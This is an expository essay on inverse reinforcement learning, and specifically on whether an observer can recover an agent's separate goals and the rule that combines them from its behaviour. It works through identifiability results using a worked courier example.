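# Recovering the components of an agent's objective from its behaviour when they combine non-additively

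## What does it mean to recover the components of an objective?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the reverse problem of extracting the reward from observed optimal behaviour. They had in mind helping machines acquire skilled behaviour and finding out what a natural system is optimising. Economists have studied nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in their survey of both fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate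 how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

Most work on recovering an objective from behaviour looks for one reward, often a weighted sum of known features. But the observed agent, called the demonstrator, may have several goals and may not add them up. A courier who wants to arrive quickly and safely might multiply the scores for the two goals, attend only to whichever is going worse, or ignore speed until the route is safe enough. Whether an observer who sees only the courier's choices can recover the separate goals and the rule that combines them depends largely on what "recover" means.

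### Rewards, policies and noisy choice

An environment consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. It does not include a reward. For the courier, a state might be a junction together with the weather, and an action a choice of road. A reward r(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. The return is the sum of these numbers over time, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as one now. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state. Below, "ordinary reward" means a reward that is a single number and depends only on the present state and action. The technical term is "scalar and Markovian".

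An action's value, Q(s, a), is the reward it brings now plus the discounted return the agent can expect afterwards. A perfect agent always picks the action with the highest value. Since real demonstrators do not, most inverse methods assume something softer, and the commonest assumption is logit choice, under which the log-odds between two actions are proportional to the difference in their values:

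ln [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] / σ

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and σ measures the noise. With σ = 1 and two actions to choose from, the agent picks the one worth one unit more about 73% of the time. As σ approaches zero, the probability of taking the best action approaches one, and as σ grows, the actions become closer to equally likely. Rawat and Rust show that two different assumptions lead to this formula. Economists assume that the agent always chooses the best action but responds to private influences the observer cannot see, while machine-learning researchers assume that the agent values randomness itself.

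In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call any such link between reward and behaviour a behavioural model. They stress that every inverse method needs one and that every simple model of human behaviour is wrong to some degree.

### Components and the rules that combine them

A component is one of the demonstrator's goals, represented by its own reward or utility function. A combination rule is the function that maps the components to the overall objective. The rule is additive if it is a weighted sum of the components, and non-additive otherwise.

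Suppose each of the courier's trips has a level of speed and a level of safety, and each level is 1, 2 or 4. There are then nine possible trips. Write (4,1) for a fast and dangerous one and (2,2) for a middling one. Different rules give these two trips different values:

| Combination rule | Value of (4,1) | Value of (2,2) | Trip the courier prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 | 4 | (4,1) |
| Sum with safety counted double | 6 | 6 | neither |
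| Product | 4 | 4 | neither |
| Minimum | 1 | 2 | (2,2) |
| Strict priority for safety | 14 | 22 | (2,2) |
| Speed, provided safety is at least 2 | inadmissible | 2 | (2,2) |
| Number of goals at level 2 or higher | 1 | 2 | (2,2) |

Under strict priority, the courier compares trips on safety and uses speed only to break ties. This gives an ordering of trips rather than a number for each, so the table's figures, ten times safety plus speed, could be replaced by any others in the same order. A courier with the opposite priority would choose (4,1). An objective with a constraint also comes in more than one version. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines one in which an agent below the threshold works on the constrained component until it reaches the threshold, and from then on cares only about the other component.

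Two further possibilities do not fit in the table. One is a concave utility of the total, which rises ever more slowly as the total grows, as the square root does. A courier who maximises the square root of the sum chooses exactly as one who maximises the sum when outcomes are certain, but the two can choose differently when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a risky road gives (4,4) or (1,1) with equal probability, and a safe road always gives (4,1). The total averages 5 on both roads, so the adding courier is indifferent. The square root of the total averages about 2.12 on the risky road and 2.24 on the safe one, so the other courier takes the safe road.

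The other possibility is that different goals apply at different times. The courier may care only about speed on dry roads and only about safety in the rain. An ordinary reward can express this if the state includes the weather, but not if the switch depends on an event the state does not record, such as a near miss an hour ago. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) point out that most inverse methods are built for rewards that do not depend on history, and propose a method for inferring "reward machines", small automata that track the relevant history and set the reward accordingly.

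Several of the non-additive rules involve interaction, meaning that the effect of one component depends on the level of another. Raising speed from 1 to 4 adds 3 under the sum, whatever the level of safety. Under the product it adds 3 when safety is 1 and 12 when safety is 4, and under the minimum it adds nothing when safety is 1 and 3 when safety is 4. The square root of the total has a milder interaction in the opposite direction, adding 0.82 when safety is 1 and 0.59 when it is 4. A rule can also be non-additive without any interaction. If the courier counts the goals at level 2 or higher, raising speed from 1 to 4 adds exactly 1 at every level of safety, but the count is not a weighted sum of speed and safety, because going from 1 to 2 adds 1 and going from 2 to 4 adds nothing.

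### Three levels at which a rule can act

A courier makes many trips, so a rule such as "attend to the worse of the two goals" is incomplete until it specifies the period it applies to. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels. The rule can act on each step's reward, and the results are then summed over time. It can act on the returns of a whole trajectory (one complete run of states and actions), and the results are then averaged over the trajectories a policy might produce. Or it can act on a policy's expected returns, which are averaged over trajectories before the rule is applied.

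Each level suits some cases. In a car crash, harm rises steeply with the force of a single impact, and many gentle bumps do not add up to one violent collision. A patient goes through a course of treatment once and cares how that one course turns out. A firm that processes thousands of videos a day cares about average power use and average delay.

The distinction makes no difference for weighted sums because a linear rule commutes with the expectation (*AETDICE*, 2026), so adding and then averaging gives the same result as averaging and then adding. For other rules, the distinction can reverse a preference. Suppose the courier makes two deliveries a day, without discounting, and can take a fast route (4,1), a careful route (1,4) or a middle route (2,2) for each. We can compare three policies. The steady courier takes the middle route twice. The alternating courier takes the fast route and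 then the careful route. The third courier tosses a coin each morning and takes either the fast route twice or the careful route twice.

| Policy | Sum, at any level | Minimum within each delivery, then added | Minimum of the day's two returns, then averaged | Minimum of the two expected returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Alternating | 10 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Coin toss | 10 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

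All three right-hand columns fall under "the minimum rule", but steadiness is best in one, alternation is best in another, and in the last the coin toss is as good as alternation. An observer who assumes the right rule but applies it at the wrong level will therefore misinterpret the courier's behaviour.

Whether standard methods apply also depends on the level. A product of speed and safety within each step assigns a number to each action in a state, so it is an ordinary reward. Inverse reinforcement learning can look for it in the usual way, but would recover only the product, not the two factors. With enough features, one can even write the product as a weighted sum. Mertens and colleagues note that with a separate feature for every state, a weighted sum can reproduce any reward on the states. An objective is therefore non-additive only relative to a chosen list of components, here speed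 and safety.

When the objective is instead the minimum of the returns, the best route for the second delivery depends on how the first was made. A courier who wants the day's lower return to be as high as possible should make the second delivery carefully if the first was fast, and take the fast route if the first was careful. No fixed number assigned to each route can account for both choices. The Bellman equation, which underlies most of reinforcement learning, computes the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. It relies on returns adding up over time, and *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies this reliance as a basic difficulty with non-linear utilities.

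Enlarging the state sometimes solves the problem. If the state includes the day's running totals, a reward given at the end of the day can equal the smaller total. Skalse and Abate allow a similar approach for curved functions of the return in certain environments, but object that designing such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward would produce different behaviour in any other. Enlarging the state does not help with rules that act on expected returns. Under any ordinary reward, the value of the coin toss is halfway between the values of the two plans it mixes, but the minimum of expected returns is 2 for each plan and 5 for the toss. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that when a rule acts on expected returns, an ordinary reward can reproduce its ranking of all policies only if some weighted sum does too. An ordinary reward can reproduce the minimum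 in degenerate cases, for example when the expected safety return never exceeds the expected speed return, because the minimum is then the expected safety return.

A demonstrator also need not keep to one level. Mertens and colleagues simulate three workers who share three tasks involving toxic substances over a 30-day month, with penalties that climb steeply around a dose of 25 in a day and 400 in a month. Ignoring random variation, matching the most skilled worker to the most toxic task gives daily doses of 17.5, 10 and 8, all below 25. Over the month, however, the most skilled worker absorbs 525, which is well above 400. Training on the daily penalty alone led to roughly this fixed assignment. Training on each month's totals led to rotation, which kept everyone near 400 but caused some bad days. Training on expected totals protected the two more skilled workers and sacrificed the third.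 An objective that multiplied the penalties from all three levels did the same even more strongly. This is a toy problem, and each objective had its own learning algorithm, so part of the difference may come from the algorithms, although the arithmetic of the doses does not depend on them.

### What counts as identifiable

Each hypothesis in a given set specifies the components, the rule that combines them and the behavioural model, and so assigns a probability to everything the observer might see. Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent for a given kind of data if they assign it the same probabilities. A quantity such as the weight on safety is identifiable if any two observationally equivalent hypotheses in the set give it the same value, and partially identifiable if unlimited data only narrow it to a set of values. Rawat and Rust frame identifiability as whether the map from rewards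 to policies can be inverted. Without further assumptions it cannot be, even for a single reward, partly because potential shaping uses a function of the state to change the reward without changing optimal behaviour.

Identifiability depends on the kind of data, not the quantity. If the observer only ever sees choices between (4,1) and (2,2), and the courier splits them evenly, the courier could be multiplying speed and safety or adding them with safety counted double. More of the same choices would not show which. Choices between (4,1) and (1,4) would, because the multiplying courier still splits them evenly, while the adding courier compares 6 with 9 and, under logit choice with σ = 1, takes the fast trip only about 5% of the time.

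### Four tasks of rising difficulty

How hard recovery is depends on what the observer already knows. The easiest case is weight recovery, where the observer knows the components and the form of the rule that combines them, but not the weights. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) treats an expert's reward as a linear combination of known features whose trade-off is hard to write down, as in driving. In the courier's case, the observer then has to find only two weights.

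Rule recovery is harder because the observer can measure speed and safety but does not know how the courier combines them. If any rule is possible, the observer must find nine values, one for each kind of trip, and learns about a trip only if the courier has the chance to take it or turn it down. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) reports that many methods use only linear rewards, although complex robotic tasks call for non-linear ones, which are harder to infer. It recommends the simplest form that is still expressive enough.

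In component recovery, the observer knows the rule for combining the components but not the components themselves. Even a plain sum doesn't determine them, because adding any quantity to one component and subtracting it from the other leaves every total unchanged. Varying the weights helps. If a route scores 5 with equal weights and 6 with safety counted double, its safety must be 1 and its speed 4. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this to learn hidden reward components from teachers who compare pairs of short behaviour clips. Each answer gives information about only one weighted combination of the components, so always using a teacher's own weights would leave the other combinations unconstrained. The system therefore asks for each judgement under a slightly different set of weights. This requires teachers to judge clips under weights other than their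 own, which is easy for a simulated teacher but may be hard for a person.

The last task is joint recovery, where neither the components nor the rule for combining them is known. The levels 1, 2 and 4 have base-2 logarithms 0, 1 and 2. A courier who multiplies the levels has exactly the same overall objective as one who adds their logarithms and raises 2 to the power of the sum. The two descriptions match on every trip and every gamble, so no observed choice can distinguish them. Only outside knowledge of what a "level of safety" is can give a reason to favour one over the other.

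The order is approximate. Recovering the components when the weights are well varied may be easier than recovering the rule from a demonstrator who takes the same three trips every day.

### Why anyone wants the parts

Some purposes don't require recovering the components. Skalse and Abate observe that if the aim is only to imitate the demonstrator, it hardly matters whether the inferred preferences are correct, as long as they help with the imitation. Their accuracy matters when someone wants to understand the demonstrator's motives.

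Recovering the components also matters for predicting behaviour in new settings. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has varied so little that economists could not tell from past behaviour what a lower tax would do. Economists instead estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and simulated the alternatives. They concluded that a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most people better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce emissions.

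An overall reward, without its parts, can be enough for forecasts like this one, but not when the new setting offers combinations the demonstrator has never faced. Suppose two couriers both prefer (2,2) to (4,1), one because safety counts three times as much as speed in a sum (8 against 7), the other because of the minimum rule (2 against 1). The city then opens a slow and very safe path, (1,4). The first courier values it at 13 and switches to it, while the second values it at 1 and keeps to (2,2). A list of the values of past trips doesn't include the new path, so the observer can work out its value only by knowing the components and the rule that combines them.

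Anyone who wants to correct one goal without disturbing another also needs to know the combination rule. Suppose an employer thinks a courier too reckless and triples the weight on safety. If the courier adds the terms, (2,2) overtakes (4,1) as intended. If the courier multiplies them, tripling the safety term triples the value of every trip, so the ranking stays the same, and under logit choice the courier only follows the old preferences more consistently. Squaring the safety term would work, since it gives (4,1) a value of 4 and (2,2) a value of 8. When several people supply the judgements, Adikari and colleagues warn that combining them into one number can blur distinct goals and dilute expertise. For example, it takes a specialist to judge whether a robot's grip is stable, though almost anyone can tell whether it has picked up an object.

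Separating an objective into parts can also explain behaviour better. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, argue that a single reward fitted closely to an expert's behaviour tends to be complicated and brittle, and that a simple reward with a few hard constraints explains the same behaviour more easily. They tested this on a small grid of terrain tiles with 20 unlabelled paths, half from a simulated walker who liked grass and half from one who liked rocks, both barred from water. Their program correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also wrongly marked some dry tiles that neither walker had happened to cross.

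## How much of a single reward can behaviour reveal?

Suppose the demonstrator has only one ordinary reward, and the observer knows the environment and has watched long enough to know the policy exactly. Many different rewards would still explain the policy equally well, and more data of the same kind would not narrow them down. This ambiguity exists even when there are no separate components to recover.

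### A perfect demonstrator

Ng and Russell pointed out the extreme case in 2000, a reward that is the same for every action in every state. Every policy is optimal under this reward, including the observed one, so an observer learns nothing from it. A reward of 1 for whatever the demonstrator does and 0 for anything else is just as uninformative. It makes the observed policy optimal because no policy could earn more than 1 per step.

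For rewards that depend only on the state, Ng and Russell also found exactly which ones fit. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_a is the table of transition probabilities under action a, P_π is the same table under the policy, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives each state's value under the policy, so the condition requires that, in every state, the average value of the next state is at least as high under the policy's action as under any other. Because the condition is linear in R, a reward of zero always satisfies it, and so does any sum of two rewards that satisfy it.

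Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity "representational", and call the rest "experimental" because another experiment might remove it. In one of their mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y on the way. Observing the agent in a maze with different walls can distinguish these two possibilities.

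### A noisy demonstrator

Noise in an agent's choices helps an observer infer its reward, because under logit choice the action probabilities show how much better one action is than another, while a perfect agent's behaviour shows only which action is best. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) work out exactly what remains undetermined about the reward.

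Let V(s) be the value of being in state s, including whatever the agent gains from its randomness or private influences, and let s′ be the next state. Logit choice implies

σ ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = σ ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

V is the only quantity on the right that the observer doesn't know. Cao and colleagues prove that replacing V with any function v of the state gives a reward that produces exactly the policy π.

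The proof uses the fact that, under logit choice, V(s) must equal σ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ), where the sum runs over the actions. If we build a reward from v and try v as the value function, Q(s, a) equals σ ln π(a | s) + v(s). The right-hand side is then v(s) + σ ln Σ π(a | s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities add to 1, so v satisfies the equation. With a discount factor below 1, the equation has only one solution, so v is the value function and π is the policy.

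Counting unknowns and constraints gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies k − 1 independent probabilities in each state, or n(k − 1) in all. So n numbers remain undetermined, one value of v for each state.

Changing v amounts to potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, for some function Φ of the state. The added terms cancel over a whole trajectory, except for −Φ at the starting state. The agent cannot change where it starts, so these terms don't affect its choices. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which Φ is the same in every state.

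### Three couriers with one policy

Suppose a courier starts each delivery either ahead of schedule or behind it. A fast delivery always leaves the courier ahead for the next one, and a slow delivery always leaves the courier behind. Let γ be 0.5 and σ be 1. Here are three possible rewards:

| Situation and action | Likes speed | Cares only about being ahead | Dislikes speed but likes being ahead |
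|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead, fast | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ahead, slow | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Behind, fast | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Behind, slow | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three couriers deliver fast 73% of the time in both situations. The courier who likes speed gains 1 immediately from a fast delivery. The courier who cares only about being ahead gains nothing immediately but starts the next delivery in a situation worth 2 more, which discounting halves to 1. The courier who dislikes speed loses 1 immediately and gains 4 later, which discounting halves to 2. Going fast therefore leaves each courier better off by 1.

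Now suppose the company changes its scheduling so that every delivery, fast or slow, leaves the courier behind. The courier who likes speed still delivers fast 73% of the time, but the figure falls to 50% for the courier who cares only about being ahead and 27% for the one who dislikes speed. If the company instead keeps the old scheduling and pays a bonus worth 1 for each fast delivery, all three couriers deliver fast 88% of the time, so this prediction is the same whichever reward is right. Rawat and Rust cite general results in which a prediction holds for every reward that fits the data.

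An observer with only one environment has to choose among the rewards by assumption. Economists often assume they know the reward of one "anchor action" in each state, which supplies exactly the n missing numbers. If slow deliveries are worth 0 in both situations, the courier must be the one who likes speed. Another common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state, in which case the courier must be the one who cares only about being ahead. Both answers fit the behaviour perfectly.

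An anchor can be credible when the analyst knows something about the action. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialised fiction in which Lee and colleagues assume that readers get nothing more from a story once they give up on it. A similar assumption about slow deliveries is harder to defend.

### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and Abate offer a general way to decide whether data are good enough for a purpose. The data suffice if any two observationally equivalent rewards give the same answer to the question being asked. The three couriers' rewards are observationally equivalent and give the same prediction for the effect of a bonus, but not for the effect of new scheduling, so the data are not enough to predict the effect of new scheduling.

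Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and shifts of reward between possible next states that leave each action's expected reward unchanged. Noisy behaviour that follows logit choice determines the reward up to shaping and these shifts, so it determines the whole ranking. A perfect demonstrator who takes each optimal action some of the time reveals which policies are optimal but, except in special cases, not how the others rank.

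None of this carries over automatically to a new environment, however similar. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, and the demonstrator gets M from reaching one and −M from reaching the other. These rewards cancel in expectation, so M cannot be inferred from behaviour. If the probabilities become 51% and 49%, the action's expected reward rises by 0.02M, which can be arbitrarily large because the old behaviour puts no limit on M. An observer may think it implausible that huge rewards happen to cancel, but behaviour in the old environment gives no reason to rule this out. A small change in the discount factor causes the same problem, because a potential that cancels exactly under the old factor leaves a remainder under the new one.

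### Watching in more than one environment

A second environment gives the observer a second copy of the equation for the reward. If the demonstrator's reward is the same in both, then

σ ln π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = σ ln π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

for every state and action, where the subscripts mark the two environments. These equations are linear, and the only unknowns are the two value functions. Cao and colleagues show that if the dynamics differ enough, or in suitable cases if only the discount factors differ, the equations fix the reward up to a constant.

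In the courier's case, changing the discount factor is enough. The log-odds of a fast delivery are u + γw, where u is the immediate gain from speed and w is the extra value of being ahead. When γ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the courier who likes speed still delivers fast 73% of the time, but the other two couriers' rates rise from 73% to 86% and 93%. An observer who sees the rate rise to 93% can solve u + 0.5w = 1 and u + 0.9w = 2.6, which gives u = −1 and w = 4.

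Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn this into an easy test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With n states, two demonstrators reveal the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients in the equations has rank 2n − 1, the highest possible because constants always drop out. For three demonstrators, the rank must be 3n − 1. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, it is easier to recover when there are fewer features.

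Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators is enough to recover the reward whenever the state includes something that evolves entirely by itself, such as the weather. Adding 10 to every reward on sunny days changes none of the courier's choices, because no choice affects how many sunny days there will be. The observer therefore cannot learn whether the courier enjoys sunshine. This matters only when a choice does affect how much sunshine the courier gets, such as a choice between jobs in two cities with different climates.

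Passing the rank test also doesn't guarantee a usable estimate. For the courier who dislikes speed, raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9 changes behaviour enough that the difference reaches twice its standard error after about 26 deliveries under each factor. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.51 moves the rate only from 73.1% to 73.9%, and reaching the same threshold takes about 26,000 deliveries under each. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities are also a problem, because even a tiny one can change a matrix's rank.

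The method also assumes that the reward is the same in both environments, which is a strong assumption when the two demonstrators are different people. The equations provide a partial check. If they have no solution, no single reward fits both policies and some assumption must be false, though this check doesn't identify which one. For example, the combination rule may act on returns, in which case there is no ordinary reward to recover.

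### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh ask how few environments an experimenter needs if they can freely change the transitions. They assume that the demonstrator acts perfectly and that its reward depends only on the state. The experimenter finds the best state through a knockout tournament, pairing the states and letting the demonstrator either stay in one or move to its partner. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each environment halves the number of candidates. A similar tournament finds the worst state.

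In each remaining state, the demonstrator then chooses between staying for certain and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the best or the worst state. The experimenter adjusts the odds, halving the range each time, until the demonstrator is nearly indifferent. The odds then show where the state's reward lies between the worst and the best. With 1,000 states and a precision of 0.001, the two tournaments and the gambles take about ten environments each, or about 30 in all. The gambles work only if the demonstrator maximises expected return. If the demonstrator dislikes risk, the experimenter will mistake that for a higher reward in the state where the demonstrator could stay.

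Few experimenters have this much control. Amin and Singh simulated an experimenter who could only move the walls of a ten-by-ten maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even for the best method that used a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated reward averaged more than 5. They propose choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible, and prove that this needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy.

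Changing the rewards can be easier than changing the environment. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), the demonstrator has an unknown intrinsic reward, and the experimenter adds a known reward to it for each task. In every state, the demonstrator can stay or move to a fixed reference state. The experimenter varies the bonus for staying and observes when the demonstrator switches. Each task halves the uncertainty about all the states at once, so ten tasks narrow a reward between −1 and 1 to a range of about 0.002. Because the bonus is in known units, it fixes the scale of the intrinsic reward, and only an additive constant remains undetermined.

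This method assumes that the intrinsic reward depends only on the state. Without that assumption, bonuses in a fixed environment could never distinguish the three couriers, because all three respond to them identically. The method also assumes that the bonus adds to the intrinsic reward without changing it. If pay made a courier take less pride in the work, the switching point would not measure the pride the courier had before.

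An assistant that acts on someone's behalf may not need to identify the reward. Amin and colleagues consider an assistant that faces tasks it did not choose and receives a demonstration after each serious mistake. They prove an upper bound on the total number of mistakes, which grows roughly with the square of the number of unknown rewards. If the same task keeps coming up, the assistant learns nothing more about the reward, but it can copy the first demonstration.

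### Reward or planning?

So far the observer has known how the demonstrator turns rewards into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent as a reward and a planner, which can be any function from rewards to policies. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. Behaviour reveals the policy, but every reward is compatible with it, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

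Three absurd explanations are available for every agent:

- The agent has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that ignores rewards.
- The agent gets 1 for doing exactly what it does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets −1 for doing exactly what it does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Every sensible explanation of an agent's behaviour also has an opposite, with the reward and the planning both reversed, that fits equally well. A courier who likes speed and plans well behaves exactly like one who hates speed and plans to get as little as possible of what he wants. Observing the courier in more environments doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same behaviour in all of them.

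Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the sensible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Each of the absurd explanations needs only a few lines beyond that program, so all three are close to the minimum length. The mirror image of a sensible explanation is also barely longer than the original, because it adds little more than two minus signs.

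They argue that a realistic account of a person must include far more, such as how much an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay, and why the shift seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this as a conjecture, pointing out that people across cultures disagree about what is rational and sometimes change their own minds. Little depends on the conjecture, because if it is false, the realistic account only ties with the absurd ones.

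The choice of programming language is a more serious gap, because one can always invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character long. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs apply to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Still, a language designed to favour the true explanation would already have to contain it.

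People nevertheless infer each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which they cannot get from observation alone. A weak assumption may be enough for a limited purpose. Skalse and Abate consider an observer who assumes a version of logit choice in which the agent ignores its own future noise. This observer will still find the right optimal policies for the environment if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best action more often than any other. That condition rules out the courier who plans to fail, but it also rules out anyone with a persistent bad habit. To rank all policies correctly, the observer can be wrong only about the amount of noise.

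Another approach is to learn the planner from tasks where the reward is known, then assume that the same planner applies in other tasks. Skalse and Abate report that in 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, and met significant practical difficulties.

The same ambiguity affects combination rules. A courier who prefers a trip scoring 2 for speed and 2 for safety to one scoring 4 for speed and 1 for safety may want to maximise the lower score. Or the courier may want to maximise the sum but attend only to the lower score when planning. The choices are the same in both cases, but the minimum rule is part of the objective in the first and a planning mistake in the second.

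### Preferences or beliefs?

Economists, who face a related problem, usually assume that the agent plans well given its own beliefs about what each action leads to. Rawat and Rust treat the discount factor, the reward and these beliefs as three unknowns that determine a single policy. With two states and two actions, there are nine unknown numbers (one discount factor, four rewards and four independent probabilities), but the policy supplies only two numbers.

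Suppose a fast road saves a courier time worth 1 but carries some risk of a crash. One courier believes the risk is 1% and would lose 200 in a crash. Another believes it is 4% and would lose 50. Both expect to lose 2 to crashes, so with σ = 1 both take the fast road 27% of the time. If both then learn that the true risk is 1%, the first courier's rate stays at 27%, while the second's rises to 62%.

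The usual solution is to assume "rational expectations", meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities, which the economist can estimate from data. Here the economist would conclude that both couriers would lose 200 in a crash, which is four times the true loss for one of them.

If the reward is known, one can instead use behaviour to infer an agent's beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players serve in order to win the game. With some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, they could infer how the players thought the direction of a serve affects their chances.

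### From the total to its parts

Suppose an observer has solved all these problems and knows, up to a constant, that a courier loses 1 by going fast and gains 4 by being ahead. The 4 could still be the sum of 3 for pay and 1 for pride, the product of 2 and 2, or the smaller of 4 and 9. The courier would behave the same way in all three cases, in every environment with the same states and actions.

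## When do choices show that objectives interact?

An observer who can measure the speed and safety of every trip still has to work out how the courier combines them. If extra speed is worth more to the courier on a safe road than on a dangerous one, the two goals interact. This may mean that the courier does not simply add them, but some interactions come only from the scale on which the observer measures value.

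### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Take the courier who multiplies speed and safety, and write down the value of four trips on two scales:

| Trip (speed, safety) | Product | Base-2 logarithm of the product |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | 0 |
| (4,1) | 4 | 2 |
| (1,4) | 4 | 2 |
| (4,4) | 16 | 4 |

On the first scale, extra speed adds more when safety is high. On the second, raising speed from 1 to 4 adds 2 at either level of safety. Both scales put the trips in the same order, so they predict the same choices whenever outcomes are certain. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, a courier who multiplies positive levels ranks trips in the same order as one who adds the logarithms of those levels. Similarly, Luce and Narens (1983) observe that physicists conventionally represent certain quantities as products, although sums of logarithms would be equally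 satisfactory.

The observer can still use the ranking to distinguish a courier who adds the raw levels, and so prefers (4,1) to (2,2), from the multiplying courier, who is indifferent between them. But the observer can't tell from the ranking whether the second courier multiplies levels or adds logarithms.

A changing trade-off is not evidence that objectives interact. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, objects to weighted sums because the wealth that would compensate someone for losing air depends on how much air they have left. This is a good objection to a weighted sum of dollars and litres, but not to every weighted sum. Someone who adds the logarithms of wealth and air, equally weighted, wants their wealth doubled each time their air is halved, so they want more money for each litre lost as the air runs out.

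Psychologists face this problem when they study memory. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagines an experiment in which people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and recall drops further in the second condition. Recall measures the quality of the stored information only indirectly, so the larger drop need not mean faster forgetting. Loftus draws four possible curves relating recall to quality. Forgetting is faster in the second condition under two of them, equally fast under the third and slower under the fourth. But even if the curve is known only to flatten as recall rises, a gap between conditions that widens towards high recall must reflect a real interaction, because converting recall back into quality stretches differences most at the top.

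Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an example closer to the courier's work. On a 100-kilometre drive, speeding up from 40 to 50 kilometres an hour saves 30 minutes, but the same increase from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. An interaction is removable if some increasing change of scale would eliminate it. To check whether psychologists knew about the problem, they asked 100 students and academics to judge invented results, and four correctly identified a removable interaction. They also found 66 significant interactions from two-by-two designs in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, of which only four were of the kind that clearly survives every such change of scale.

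Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, extend the warning beyond interactions. A two-by-two design yields three effects, one for each factor and one for their interaction, and the smallest of the three is always uninterpretable. A short calculation shows why. Call the four values w > x > y > z. Each effect compares the total of two values with the total of the other two, so the three effects have sizes

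w + x − y − z,  w + y − x − z  and  |w + z − x − y|.

The first two are positive on any increasing scale. The second is the sum of the gaps w − x and y − z, and the third is their difference, so the third is always the smallest. Stretching one gap or the other can make the third positive, negative or zero.

The interaction is often the smallest effect, and therefore the one that can't be interpreted. This changes when a courier prefers to go faster on safe roads but slower on dangerous ones. No increasing change of scale can remove that reversal, and a main effect becomes the one that can't be interpreted.

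### Testing a ranking for additivity

Three or more levels of each component allow a sharper test. Additive conjoint measurement, which *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* traces to Debreu in 1960 and to Luce and Tukey in 1964, asks whether any functions f and g make

f(speed) + g(safety)

rank the trips as the courier does. "Additive" here allows each component its own rescaling, so the multiplying courier counts as additive.

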